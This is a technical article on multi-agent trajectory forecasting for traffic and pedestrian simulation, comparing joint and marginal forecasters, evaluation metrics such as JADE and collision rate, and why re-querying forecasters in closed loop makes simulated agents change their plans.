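The simplest way to coordinate A and B is to give them the same latent variable. According to Finet and colleagues, SocialGAN, a pedestrian forecaster from 2018, did this with a related type of network by giving all the agents' decoders one shared draw. If negative values mean that A goes first and positive values mean that B goes first, the two cars' predictions will always agree on the order. But a neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so some values between the two outcomes must make both cars half yield, and some draws will land there.

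Konstantinidis and colleagues instead gave each agent its own latent variables, and mention a shared one as future work. The program draws each agent's variables separately, from distributions the network sets using the whole scene. At the crossing it may draw "in a hurry" for both A and B, and they collide unless the decoder, which receives both draws, can determine who gives way. The researchers think that unrealistic combinations of latent variables caused the extra collisions in their tests.

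### Building the scene gradually

*MotionLM* divides the future into half-second steps and describes each agent's motion in a step by a token, one item from a fixed list of small movements. It draws a token for every agent, adds these to the history, and continues:

$$P(Y^1,\dots,Y^N \mid X, m) = \prod_{t}\prod_{i=1}^{N} P\left(a^i_t \mid a_{<t}, X, m\right)$$

where $a^i_t$ is agent $i$'s token at step $t$ and $a_{<t}$ stands for everyone's earlier tokens. Because the draws within a step are independent, A and B can coordinate only through earlier steps.

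In a much simplified, invented example, A and B each choose at random at every step between pressing on and easing off. As soon as they choose differently, the one that pressed on has the lead and the other yields. After a single independent draw, there is a one-in-two chance that neither has the lead. After four steps, or 2 seconds, that chance falls to one in 16. In that case the cars are close to the crossing and may crash. A real token model can do better, because it can learn that drivers build on a small lead.

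An 8-second forecast takes 16 sequential steps, and each additional sample of the future repeats all of them. A simulator that requests a new forecast every half second only has to compute the first step of each one, which makes this construction attractive for closed-loop traffic.

Diffusion models also build a scene gradually, but they work on all moments at once. They start with random noise in place of every agent's path. A network then removes the noise a little at a time, processing all the agents together, until a complete scene remains. Each run gives one sample from the joint distribution. *Diverse Yet Consistent*, which forecasts human motion, adds a step that refines the agents' paths jointly, on the grounds that diversity and consistency are hard to achieve together.

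A diffusion model needs many passes through the network for each scene. If each forecast takes 50 passes (a made-up but realistic number), an 8-second rollout that queries the model every tenth of a second needs 4,000. This amount of computation is a problem for SceneDiffuser, a diffusion model made for traffic simulation, when it runs in closed loop.

Developers can steer the noise removal with a penalty. MotionDiffuser, a diffusion forecaster for traffic, has one that grows when two agents come closer than a chosen distance. At the crossing, such a penalty discourages the crash but is zero for the stall, because two waiting cars stay well apart. Like the ban on overlapping paths, it does not specify who should go first.

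### One base model, several constructions

Most published results can't show which construction is best, because each construction comes with its own network, data processing and training. Konstantinidis and colleagues removed many of these differences by building several constructions on SIMPL. They used Argoverse 2, which has 250,000 scenes, each with 5 seconds of past motion and 6 seconds to forecast. All versions had internal features of the same size and the same number of layers for relating agents to each other and to the map. The errors below are for the best of six predicted scenes.

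| Construction | Final error | Average error | Collision rate | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal modes, recombined by probability | 2.46 m | 0.98 m | 0.94% | 31.6 ms |
| Scene loss, nothing else changed | 2.52 m | 1.03 m | 0.93% | 16.3 ms |
| Scene loss, separate output network for each scene | 2.32 m | 0.95 m | 0.91% | 17.1 ms |
| The same, with information passed between scenes | 2.20 m | 0.90 m | 0.85% | 19.5 ms |
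| CVAE, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 2.06 m | 0.86 m | 1.65% | 22.7 ms |
| CVAE, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 2.09 m | 0.87 m | 1.21% | 22.7 ms |

The scene loss did poorly on its own because all six scenes shared one output network, so correcting one scene disturbed the others. Separate output networks solved this problem, and the version that also passed information between the scenes improved accuracy and reduced collisions.

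Recombining marginal modes took longer in heavier traffic. Each additional agent added about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with around a hundredth of a millisecond for the scene-loss version. (The CVAE's time also rose with the number of agents and lanes, because it processes the full scene again for each sample.)

The CVAEs may be more accurate partly because they trained for 80 rounds instead of 50, which the researchers considered fair because the CVAEs hadn't finished learning. A small $\beta$ allows more varied latent variables, but also combinations that make no sense. The researchers also replaced one of the six random draws with the average value of the latent variables. For the smaller $\beta$, this cut the final error to 2.01 m and the collision rate to 1.53%.

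All of these scores, including the collision rate, cover only the one of the six forecast scenes that is closest to the recording. Konstantinidis and colleagues examined the other five by looking at individual examples. In one, a car has to yield to another before continuing. The best scene-loss version produced one scene in which both cars suddenly drove backwards and another in which they stopped abruptly. None of its six scenes contained the left turn that the yielding car actually made. In the scenes from the CVAE with the smaller $\beta$, this car always yielded, then turned left in some and went straight in others. With the larger $\beta$, the scenes were plausible but nearly the same.

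Konstantinidis and colleagues show four such situations on their project page. In another, again only the CVAE with the smaller $\beta$ produced several truly different futures, and in one, no version predicted the car's unusual path. A few examples can't show how often a forecaster produces an absurd scene. But for traffic that draws from all of a forecaster's scenes, these examples matter more than small differences in the error of its best scene. They favor the CVAE, if the developer can deal with its collisions.

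None of these examples quite matches the crossing, because in the first the other car was already accelerating and everyone could see who would go first. The comparison also leaves out learned pair scores, ordered forecasts, token models and diffusion, so no equally fair ranking covers all the constructions.

### The cost in accuracy for each car

Despite a common objection, joint forecasters can in principle forecast each car as accurately as marginal forecasters do, since a correct joint distribution contains the correct marginals.

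The main evidence for the objection is that Scene Transformer's joint version had larger per-agent errors than its marginal version. The gap was wider in the tests with up to 40 agents, where Luo and colleagues measured an average error of 0.61 m for the joint version and 0.35 m for the marginal one.

Luo and colleagues' own method lost almost no accuracy in the same tests. Its average error per agent was 0.31 m, compared with 0.30 m for the marginal forecaster it started from, and the main accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.49. *QCNeXt* (2023), another joint forecaster, reports no loss of accuracy.

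The number of paths probably explains much of the disagreement. A network's six scene-wide modes must cover everything that might happen anywhere in the scene, so few are left for any one car's choices. JFP keeps six candidate paths for each agent and only learns how to combine them. The loss of accuracy for individual cars therefore seems to come from forcing all agents to share a few scenes. A developer who also needs that accuracy can choose a construction that avoids the loss.

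### Repairing a forecaster after training

A developer who already has a good forecaster may prefer to adjust it. Azevedo and colleagues do this with preference optimization, a technique from the training of language models, in which people compare two answers and training makes the better one more probable. For traffic, a program can do the comparing:

1. Let the trained forecaster output its paths, and combine them by rank, so that every agent's most likely path goes into the first scene, every second most likely path into the second, and so on.
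2. Rank the scenes by their distance from the recording, with a large penalty for agents that come too close to each other.
3. Train the forecaster a little further, so that scenes near the top of the ranking become more probable.

For two scenes, the loss in step 3 is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_{\text{better}} - \beta \log \pi_{\text{worse}} - \gamma\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the forecast probability of a scene and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This $\beta$, unrelated to the CVAE's, controls how strongly differences in probability count, and $\gamma$ demands a margin between the two scenes. The margin is essential: without it, collisions more than tripled. The extra training uses only about 15% of the original data, and the finished forecaster runs as fast as before.

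At the crossing, the change can be tiny. With the earlier probabilities of going first, 52% for A and 51% for B, combining modes by rank pairs the two "goes first" modes, so the cars crash. If B's probability falls below 50%, B's modes swap ranks and both scenes make sense, even though the predicted paths are the same.

Azevedo and colleagues tested the method on four forecasters. QCNet is marginal, BeTop is joint, and FJMP appears with and without its arrows:

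| Forecaster | Dataset | Scenes with a collision | Weighted by probability | Joint final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Argoverse 2 | 0.86% → 0.63% | 0.29% → 0.12% | 1.37 → 1.38 m |
| FJMP without arrows | Argoverse 2 | 2.84% → 2.65% | 2.54% → 1.43% | 2.13 → 2.20 m |
| FJMP | Argoverse 2 | 2.53% → 2.52% | 2.94% → 2.78% | 2.01 → 2.02 m |
| FJMP | INTERACTION | 0.010% → 0.008% | 0.010% → 0.009% | 0.63 → 0.75 m |
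| BeTop | Waymo | 1.28% → 0.81% | 1.16% → 0.72% | 4.15 → 4.45 m |

QCNet's collision rate fell a great deal, while its predictions became about a centimetre less accurate. FJMP improved little, and on INTERACTION it lost a lot of accuracy to lower a collision rate that was already close to zero. Azevedo and colleagues attribute this to FJMP's modes, which were often nearly identical. If B goes first in every path predicted for it, reordering those paths doesn't help. More variety helped QCNet, whose collisions fell by 64% when it produced 15 scenes and kept the six most probable.

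The collision penalty made very little difference. When the researchers ranked QCNet's scenes by distance alone, the collision rate was 0.60%, slightly lower than with the penalty. Most of the benefit seems to come from judging whole scenes. Using the penalty directly as the training loss produced unrealistic paths.

A collision in these tests means that two agents come within 1 m of each other. The forecasts track one point per agent, so two cars can overlap along their sides without being counted as a collision. The true number of impossible scenes is therefore probably higher than the measured number, both before and after the repair.

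*JACoP* (Liu, Mrdovic and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes nearly all collisions, though for pedestrians. Its forecaster selects typical paths for each person, discards those that run into obstacles, and scores pairs of paths much as JFP does, giving any pair that collides a very low score. It then draws scenes by Gibbs sampling. It starts with an independent draw for each person, then repeatedly redraws each person's path given the current paths of the others. It discards the early rounds and keeps 20 later ones as forecasts.

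Most of the reduction in collisions comes from the Gibbs sampling. In the most crowded of five test locations, with about 26 people per scene, 25% of the paths collided when Liu and colleagues used the pair scores only to rank each person's paths and combined them by rank, compared with 0.6% when they used Gibbs sampling. The four older forecasters in the comparison had collision rates of 18% to 23%.

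Gibbs sampling could get stuck on one outcome at the crossing. Suppose the current scene has A going first and B yielding. Redrawing B gives "yields" again, because the alternative is a crash. Redrawing A gives "goes first" again if the pair scores make a stall very unlikely. All 20 forecasts may then show A going first, although B should go first half the time. The supplement to *JACoP* (2026) suggests running a separate chain for each forecast to save time. This would also help with the sticking, since different chains could settle on different outcomes.

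JACoP's supplement also tests whether its sampling stage can improve the output of an existing pedestrian forecaster, AgentFormer. In the crowded location, collisions fell from 20.5% to 1.4%, but the average error of the best whole-scene forecast rose from 0.62 m to 0.91 m. The error also rose at three of the other four locations and stayed the same at the fourth. Part of the increase came from the obstacle filter, which discarded most of AgentFormer's paths and left the sampler with poor ones to choose from. The complete JACoP system had a lower error of 0.72 m in the crowded location, though one older forecaster had an error of 0.50 m there.

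A forecaster used for simulation should match the collision rate of real crowds, even when that rate is well above zero. The researchers counted two pedestrians as colliding if they came within 0.2 m of each other, and in the crowded location 3.5% of the recorded paths did so. JACoP's rate was 0.6%, so pedestrians in a crowd simulated from its forecasts would come this close less often than those in the real one.

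## Scoring forecasts against recorded drives, and what displacement error misses

Developers usually score forecasters in open loop, against recorded drives. A recording contains only one future and a forecaster produces several, so the usual scores count only the forecast closest to the recording. When a scene has more than one agent, the closest forecast can be chosen separately for each agent or once for the whole scene.

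### One minimum per agent or one per scene

Suppose a forecaster outputs $K$ scenes, each with a path for all $N$ agents. Let $d^i_k$ be the distance between agent $i$'s path in scene $k$ and its recorded path, averaged over all time steps, and let $f^i_k$ be the distance at the last time step. The four standard scores are

$$\text{minADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\, d^i_k, \qquad \text{JADE} = \min_{k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^i_k$$

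$$\text{minFDE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\, f^i_k, \qquad \text{JFDE} = \min_{k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f^i_k$$

ADE stands for average displacement error, FDE for final displacement error, and J for joint. The scores on the left take a minimum for each agent and then average over the agents. Those on the right average over the agents first and then take one minimum for the scene. Per-agent and scene losses in training differ in the same way. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, chose the names JADE and JFDE for scores that vehicle researchers already used under the name "scene-level". (Their formulas print squared distances, although their results are in metres. Waymo defines its joint scores with plain distances, as here.)

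In an invented example, the recording shows A going and B waiting, and the paths for going and waiting lie 8 m apart on average. Two forecasters each offer two scenes:

| Forecaster | Scene | A's error | B's error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both go | 0 m | 8 m | 4 m |
| 1 | Both wait | 8 m | 0 m | 4 m |
| 2 | A goes, B waits | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 | B goes, A waits | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m |

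Both forecasters have a minADE of 0, because each car's recorded path appears in their output. JADE is 4 m for forecaster 1 and 0 for forecaster 2. Forecaster 1 predicts only a crash and a stall, neither of which happens in the recordings.

Joint displacement error can also favor an impossible scene over a possible one, because it measures closeness to the one future that happened. In the table, the crash is 4 m from the recording, while "B goes, A waits", which is good driving, is 8 m away. A forecaster that offered only the crash would get a better JADE than one that offered only "B goes, A waits".

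A planner's decisions can depend on how agents' futures are paired, which per-agent scores ignore. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, trained forecasters whose predicted scenes each pair one future for the autonomous vehicle with one for the surrounding traffic. Wang then replaced the learned pairs with every combination of vehicle and traffic futures, multiplying their probabilities. Each agent kept the same paths and probabilities, so the per-agent scores didn't change, but the planner made a different choice in 3.0% of 1,400 test scenes. The figure rose to 8.1% with a setting that gave more weight to predicted scenes in which the vehicle's path resembled the plan under consideration.

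The experiment does not show that the learned pairs led to better choices. The differences in outcome were within statistical noise, and the recorded traffic could not react to a plan the real vehicle never carried out. Breaking up the pairs also made the planner spread its weight over more traffic futures, which may have caused some of the changed choices.

### Rescoring pedestrian forecasters

Researchers adopted joint scores later for pedestrian forecasting than for vehicle forecasting. In 2023, Weng and colleagues rescored seven pedestrian forecasters, retraining some so that all worked under the same conditions. They used two datasets, ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset. ETH/UCY contains overhead recordings of pedestrians in five places. They trained on four places and tested on the fifth, repeating this so that each place served once as the test set. The Stanford Drone Dataset contains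 recordings of a university campus from above. Each forecaster received 3.2 seconds of motion and produced 20 samples of the next 4.8 seconds, each containing a path for everyone in the scene.

The table gives the average errors over the five ETH/UCY locations. The last two rows show versions that Weng and colleagues trained with an additional joint loss.

| Forecaster | minADE | JADE | minFDE | JFDE |
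|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GAN | 0.53 m | 0.59 m | 1.07 m | 1.21 m |
| Trajectron++ | 0.32 m | 0.45 m | 0.55 m | 0.87 m |
| PECNet | 0.30 m | 0.47 m | 0.55 m | 0.97 m |
| Y-Net | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.45 m | 0.97 m |
| MemoNet | 0.22 m | 0.43 m | 0.36 m | 0.87 m |
| View Vertically | 0.27 m | 0.41 m | 0.40 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 m | 0.38 m | 0.39 m | 0.75 m |
| View Vertically, joint loss added | 0.29 m | 0.39 m | 0.41 m | 0.68 m |
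| AgentFormer, joint loss added | 0.25 m | 0.36 m | 0.41 m | 0.67 m |

Joint errors were roughly twice as large as per-agent errors for the forecasters with the best per-agent scores, but only about an eighth larger for S-GAN. Weng and colleagues describe them as about twice as large for all the forecasters. The ranking also changed. MemoNet had the lowest minADE of the seven original forecasters but only the third-lowest JADE, and Y-Net dropped from third to sixth.

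The increase is much larger in crowded scenes. At the least crowded location, with an average of 1.4 people per sequence, MemoNet's average error rose by 22% under joint scoring. At the most crowded, with about 26 people, the error nearly tripled, from 0.24 m to 0.69 m.

Weng and colleagues conclude that per-agent scores give an overly optimistic picture of joint forecasts. But JADE can never be lower than minADE, and even a perfect forecaster would show a gap between them. For example, a test might contain ten separate crossings like the one with A and B, each with a 50% chance of either order. If a forecaster draws 20 scenes from exactly the right distribution, at least one is almost certain to contain the right path for any given car, so minADE is practically zero. The best scene gets only about eight of the ten crossings right on average, which gives a JADE of about 1.7 m, because 20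 scenes can cover only a small fraction of the 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes.

A large gap between minADE and JADE is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster models interactions badly. The change in ranking is better evidence, because all seven forecasters were scored on the same scenes with the same number of samples. For the same reason, JADE values from scenes with different numbers of agents are not comparable.

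### The effect of adding a joint loss

Weng and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce the joint errors by adding a joint term to the losses of AgentFormer and View Vertically, without changing the networks. AgentFormer's JADE fell by 7% and its JFDE by 10%, while View Vertically's fell by 4% and 7%. Per-agent errors rose for both models, with minADE increasing by 5% for AgentFormer and 9% for View Vertically.

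Most of the benefit came from busy locations. At the busiest location, View Vertically's JADE fell by 20%, but at the quietest it rose by 16%. Weng and colleagues suggest that considering joint behaviour may interfere with the model's predictions in simple scenes.

The per-agent terms also mattered. When AgentFormer was trained with the joint term alone, its JADE was 0.386 m, compared with 0.384 m for the original and 0.357 m with both kinds of term. Similarly, Konstantinidis and colleagues found that position errors for vehicles rose when they used a scene loss alone. For a developer who wants better joint scores, adding a scene loss to the existing loss is probably a better first step than replacing it.

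Weng and colleagues' collision results are harder to interpret because their table's heading and caption disagree about which of its two collision rates is averaged over all samples and which covers only the best one. They report that the added loss reduced AgentFormer's rate over all samples from 6.3% to 5.4%, but the other rate rose from 14.8% to 15.9%. For the busiest location, their two rates are 20.4% and 36.2%. Liu and colleagues measured 20.5% for AgentFormer there over all samples, so the smaller rates are probably the averages and the reported improvement is probably real. It is still small compared with the remaining gap, since only 0.5% of the recorded pedestrians collided by the same definition.

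### How counting the best sample rewards unlikely modes

AgentFormer's forecasts often showed a standing pedestrian suddenly walking off, although only about 5.5% of the pedestrians in ETH/UCY do this. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the per-agent loss, which rewards the same forecasts as a per-agent score. Such a score picks the best path for each person separately, so with 20 samples and $N$ people it chooses among $20^N$ combinations of paths. A forecaster can therefore fill most of its samples with unlikely behaviour without worsening its score.

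Suppose that one standing person in 20 starts to walk (an invented figure). A calibrated forecaster gives each sample a 5% chance of showing the person walking, so in 36% of the cases where the person does walk, none of its 20 samples shows it. A second forecaster gives each sample a 50% chance. Its 20 samples almost always include both outcomes, so it scores better on minADE than the calibrated forecaster.

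Joint scoring reverses the result in a crowd. If ten standing people all stay put, the honest forecaster predicts all ten correctly in 60% of its samples. The second forecaster does so in only 0.1% of its samples, and has a 2% chance of doing so at least once in 20 samples.

With only two cars, however, a forecaster can easily use the same trick to lower its JADE. Suppose A goes first in 90% of the recordings, and a forecaster always outputs one scene in which A goes first and five in which B does. Its JADE is always zero, because one of the six scenes always matches the recording. A simulator that picks one of the six at random would let B go first 83% of the time, compared with 10% in the recordings.

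Liu and colleagues argue that scoring only the best sample encourages forecasters to scatter their predictions so that one lands near the recording. They therefore also average the error over all samples. At the busiest location, AgentFormer's error was 0.25 m for each person's best path and 1.01 m averaged over all paths. Simulated traffic follows a randomly chosen sample, so the average error is a better measure of how far it would typically stray from the recording.

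Averaging the error over all samples has the opposite bias. If A goes first in 90% of cases and a wrong order gives an error of 8 m, a forecaster that samples the two orders in the right proportions has an expected error of 1.44 m. A forecaster that always predicts "A goes first" has a lower expected error, 0.8 m, because samples of the rarer order are usually wrong. A developer who selects forecasters by this score would end up with traffic in which B never goes first.

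### Scoring the probabilities

Some benchmarks also score the probabilities that accompany the forecasts. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) describes the version for Argoverse 2, which adds a penalty to the final error:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1-\pi)^2$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to its closest path. At the crossing where A goes first 90% of the time, a forecaster that gives the two orders 90% and 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. Giving 100% to "A goes first" costs 0.10, and giving 50% to each costs 0.25. Honest probabilities therefore score best, which neither minADE nor JADE can ensure. With three or more modes the formula is less reliable, because a forecaster can lower its expected penalty by exaggerating the likely modes.

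Waymo uses a more complicated score called Soft mAP. For pairs of agents, it works as follows:

1. A forecast scene counts as a match if, at a given moment, both agents are close enough to their recorded positions, measured along and across the direction of travel. The limits are tighter for slow agents.
2. The scoring program sorts the recorded scenes into eight groups by the first agent's manoeuvre, such as going straight or turning left.
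3. Within a group, it ranks all forecasts by their confidence. The most confident match for each recording is a hit, and every forecast that doesn't match is a false alarm. Further matches for the same recording don't count either way.
4. It computes how well the hits rank above the false alarms, then averages over the groups, over the types of agent, and over three moments: 3, 5 and 8 seconds into the future.

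Soft mAP penalizes confidence in scenes that don't happen, so five absurd scenes beside a good one can lower the score. However, the score depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would change how often a simulator draws each scene but would not change the score.

### Which benchmarks use joint scores in 2026

JFDE has several names. Waymo calls it minFDE in its joint benchmark, and Konstantinidis and colleagues call it minSFDE. On Argoverse 2 it is called avgMinFDE. The definitions in *SRefiner* (2025) and *DECAMP* (2025) use the same scene, or "world", for all agents, although "avgMin" suggests taking each agent's minimum first. According to *SRefiner*, the INTERACTION dataset's minJointFDE is the same metric.

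The main benchmarks differ in what they score:

| Benchmark | What it scores | Main score | Joint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo *Interaction Prediction* | Two interacting agents | Soft mAP for the pair | Yes |
| Waymo *Motion Prediction* | Up to eight agents, separately | Soft mAP per agent | No |
| Argoverse 2, multi-agent | All agents marked for scoring | JFDE with the Brier penalty | Yes |
| Argoverse 2, single-agent | One chosen agent | Brier-minFDE | No |
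| INTERACTION, joint | Several agents | JFDE and JADE | Yes |
| nuScenes | Agents separately | minADE, best of 5 | No |
| ETH/UCY and Stanford Drone | Pedestrians | minADE and minFDE, best of 20 | Usually not |

Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* explains how its two challenges differ. *IMR* (2026) compares multi-agent forecasters by JFDE with the Brier penalty. *ILNet* (2025) lists the joint scores as INTERACTION's official scores, and *Foresight in Motion* (2025) lists minADE as the ranking score for nuScenes.

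Not every joint leaderboard in the table is still open. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official Argoverse 2 leaderboard no longer takes submissions. Researchers can still calculate the joint scores on its public validation data, but the organizers no longer check new results on hidden recordings. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* leaderboard is still open, but it scores forecasts for pairs of agents, so a high rank gives little information about how well a model would forecast a junction with eight.

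Research on pedestrian forecasting has changed slowly since 2023. Chen, Li and their co-authors still compare forecasters by the best of 20 predicted paths for each person, while Liu and colleagues report JADE and JFDE alongside per-agent scores.

### Counting collisions between forecast paths

A collision rate checks the forecast scene directly, without comparing it with the recording. Weng and colleagues define it as the share of agents whose path comes too close to that of another agent in the same scene at the same time. Averaged over all forecast scenes, it is

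$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c^i_k$$

where $c^i_k$ is 1 if agent $i$ collides with anyone in scene $k$, and 0 otherwise. In the example with two forecasters, the rate is 50% for the one that offers "both go" and "both wait", and zero for the other.

This score can expose errors that per-agent distances miss. Wang and colleagues combined paths predicted by the marginal forecaster SIMPL into one scene, choosing the path with the smallest final error for each agent. The scene did well on distance but poorly on collisions.

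A forecaster's collision rate depends on which of its predicted scenes are counted. Konstantinidis and colleagues count collisions only in the scene closest to the recording, and Waymo counts overlaps only in the scene with the highest confidence. If a forecaster predicts one correct scene and five with crashes, its collision rate is zero by the first method and 83% when averaged over all six scenes. A developer whose simulated traffic draws from all the scenes needs the average, weighted by the probability of drawing each one.

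Benchmarks also define contact differently, so their collision rates are not comparable. Weng and colleagues use a distance of 0.2 m between pedestrians, and they check the lines between successive positions to catch two people passing through each other between time steps. *BEVTraj* uses 1 m between vehicles for one of its rates and 1.6 m for another, which counts only cases that last for two consecutive steps. Waymo checks the forecast agents for contact with each other and with every visible object in the scene.

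The main weakness of collision rate is that agents can avoid collisions by doing nothing. A forecaster that predicts in every scene that both agents will wait has a collision rate of zero, but its traffic would never cross the junction. Forecasts that send every agent in a different direction would also score well.

Real forecasters show a milder form of this conflict. Liu and colleagues compared four forecasters on the Stanford Drone Dataset. JACoP had the lowest collision rate (0.2%) but the highest JADE (11.5 pixels), while the forecaster with the lowest JADE (9.5 pixels) had a collision rate of 1.0%. A collision rate is only useful alongside a score that penalizes agents for failing to move as real ones do.

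### What one forecast per scene leaves out

A simulator that re-queries the forecaster often never uses most of what these benchmarks score. If it re-queries every half second, it discards each forecast long before the 3-second mark, where Soft mAP is first measured. The half second it does use has no direct effect on the forecaster's rank.

Scoring forecasts one at a time also misses inconsistency between successive forecasts. Suppose the motion of A and B doesn't yet indicate who will go first, and the forecaster gives 50% to each of the two sensible scenes. JADE is zero, no paths collide, and the probabilities are exactly right. If a simulator queries this forecaster every 0.1 seconds, draws a new scene each time, and the motion stays just as ambiguous for one second, all ten draws have the same car going first in only one run out of 512. In every other run, the cars swap roles at least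 once, although each of the ten forecasts would get a perfect score. Detecting this requires comparing at least two forecasts of the same scene, made a short time apart.

The inputs also differ. In a benchmark, the history given to the forecaster is recorded entirely from real road users. In a simulator, after the first 11 steps, the 1.1-second history of the simulated agents consists entirely of simulated motion. By then, B may have drifted towards the edge of its lane or slowed to a speed that no driver would choose there. The test set may contain nothing similar, and there is no recording of what happened next, so displacement error cannot be calculated. Waymo avoids this problem in its *Sim Agents* benchmark by asking for 32 futures generated step by step and comparing their overall behaviour with the recordings.

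## Running a forecaster in the loop, and why its agents change their plans

When a forecaster drives car B, B may start to yield, speed up and then brake again, although nothing else on the road has changed. In theory, a simulator can re-query an accurate forecaster at any frequency without doing harm. The reversals happen because real forecasters fall short of the theory in specific ways.

### The re-query procedure

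The simulator observes the last 1.1 seconds of motion, queries the forecaster for several possible futures and chooses one. It executes that future for one re-query interval $\Delta$, discards the rest and repeats the cycle.

Discarding the rest of the forecast also discards the decision behind it. The next query receives only the motion that resulted from that decision, which at an interval of 0.1 seconds is one new observation out of 11. MVTA, a traffic model presented in *Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023), forecasts one second at every step and uses the first 0.1 seconds.

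Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, compare re-querying to model predictive control, a long-established method in which a controller plans ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. In model predictive control, however, plans are chosen to meet a fixed goal, so two plans made a tenth of a second apart are usually similar. A forecaster has several plausible answers and no goal that would favor the same one each time, so an agent's plan can change from one query to the next.

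Rahmani and colleagues say that a joint forecaster used in this way is "not trained to maintain coherent behavior across successive re-invocations". In *SceneDiffuser*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024) go further, saying that executing only the first step and discarding the rest leads to inconsistent plans, and then to compounding errors. Ordinary training does consist of single forecasts, with no comparison between one and the next, but this doesn't mean that the agents must be incoherent.

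### Why discarding most of a forecast is harmless in theory

Let $y_t$ stand for the positions of all agents at step $t$, and $x$ for everything that happened before the rollout began. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of the whole rollout into single steps:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A simulator can therefore draw $y_1$, add it to the past, draw $y_2$ given that past, and so on. The result has the same distribution as a single draw of the whole future.

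A forecaster outputs more than the next step, but this makes no difference. Suppose the simulator draws a full future from $P(y_t,\dots,y_T \mid x, y_{<t})$ and keeps only $y_t$. The kept part then follows

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{y_{t+1},\dots,y_T} P(y_t,\dots,y_T \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the factor that the chain rule needs. Throwing away the rest of the future amounts to summing over it.

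At the crossing, suppose the first draw is "A goes first, B yields", and the simulator executes a tenth of a second of it. If the opposite scene, in which B goes first, begins with the same motion, the discarded choice has had no effect yet, so drawing again is fair. If the two scenes begin differently, the executed motion identifies which one is under way, and an exact forecaster will continue it. The simulator doesn't need to store the decision in either case. Successive forecasts may even have different cars going first, and the traffic will still be right as long as the executed motion is the same in both scenes.

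The argument also helps marginal forecasters. If no agent can react to another within one step, the factor for each step splits further:

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_t^i \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If agents coordinate only through their shared past, drawing each agent's next move separately reproduces the joint distribution. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this assumption is reasonable because drivers need about half a second to respond to braking ahead. It can still fail if two drivers share information that the data don't contain. For example, if A's driver has just waved B through, their next moves are correlated even though neither driver is reacting to the other within that step. Separate draws lose this correlation, although later queries can correct some of the resulting error because they include both moves.

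*MotionLM*, for example, is trained in a way that follows the chain rule directly. At each step, training raises the probability of the recorded next move, given the recorded moves before it. Recorded drivers mostly continue what they have begun, so a model that predicts their next moves correctly has learned coherence without special training for it. *MotionLM* trains on 1.1 million 9-second windows cut from about 100,000 longer scenes, so many windows start with a car partway through a manoeuvre.

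Practical results give the theory some support. MVTA re-queries at every step, and an enhanced version of it won Waymo's simulation challenge in 2023. But MVTA's training included its own rollouts. The baseline that Montali and colleagues built from an ordinary open-loop forecaster became less realistic when they queried it more often.

This baseline must have broken at least one condition of the chain-rule argument. The forecaster has to receive the whole past, give exact probabilities, and stay accurate in every situation the simulation leads to, and the simulator has to sample in proportion to those probabilities.

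### Drawing the mode again and again

The most direct way to get incoherent traffic is to draw a new mode at every query while the forecaster's mode probabilities stay the same. Suppose B approaches the crossing at 10 m/s. It accelerates at 1 m/s² in the mode "goes first" and brakes at 2 m/s² in the mode "yields". The forecaster assigns each mode a probability of 50% at every query, whatever B has done since the last one.

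If the simulator draws once and keeps to the result for 3 seconds, B ends up at 13 m/s or 4 m/s. If it draws every tenth of a second, B gets 30 separate draws. Its average acceleration is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$ m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² for each draw. The speed after 3 seconds is then

$$10 - 0.5 \times 3 \;\pm\; 1.5 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{30} \;\approx\; 8.5 \pm 0.8 \text{ m/s}$$

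| | Speed after 3 s | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, "goes first" | 13 m/s | 34.5 m |
| One draw, "yields" | 4 m/s | 21 m |
| Thirty draws | 8.5 ± 0.8 m/s | 27.8 ± 1.4 m |

Thirty draws produce neither behaviour. B approaches the crossing at a speed that no driver in either group would be driving at, and switches between accelerating and braking about 15 times on the way.

Querying the forecaster more often makes the traffic more uniform. Over $T$ seconds, the spread in speed is $1.5\sqrt{T\Delta}$, which shrinks towards zero as the interval $\Delta$ between queries gets shorter. In the limit, every simulated driver follows the average of the two modes, even though each forecast contained both.

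A joint forecaster doesn't prevent this. Suppose A and B both start 30 m from the crossing point, and each forecast correctly has one car going first and the other yielding. A single draw would bring the first car to the crossing point after 2.6 seconds, while the other would stop 5 m short of it. With a new draw every tenth of a second, the cars keep swapping roles, and both arrive after about 3.3 seconds at roughly 8 m/s. If they are 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, they collide in about 95% of rollouts, although none of the forecasts contained a collision. (This is an extreme case, because a real forecaster would probably stop giving even odds once the cars got close.)

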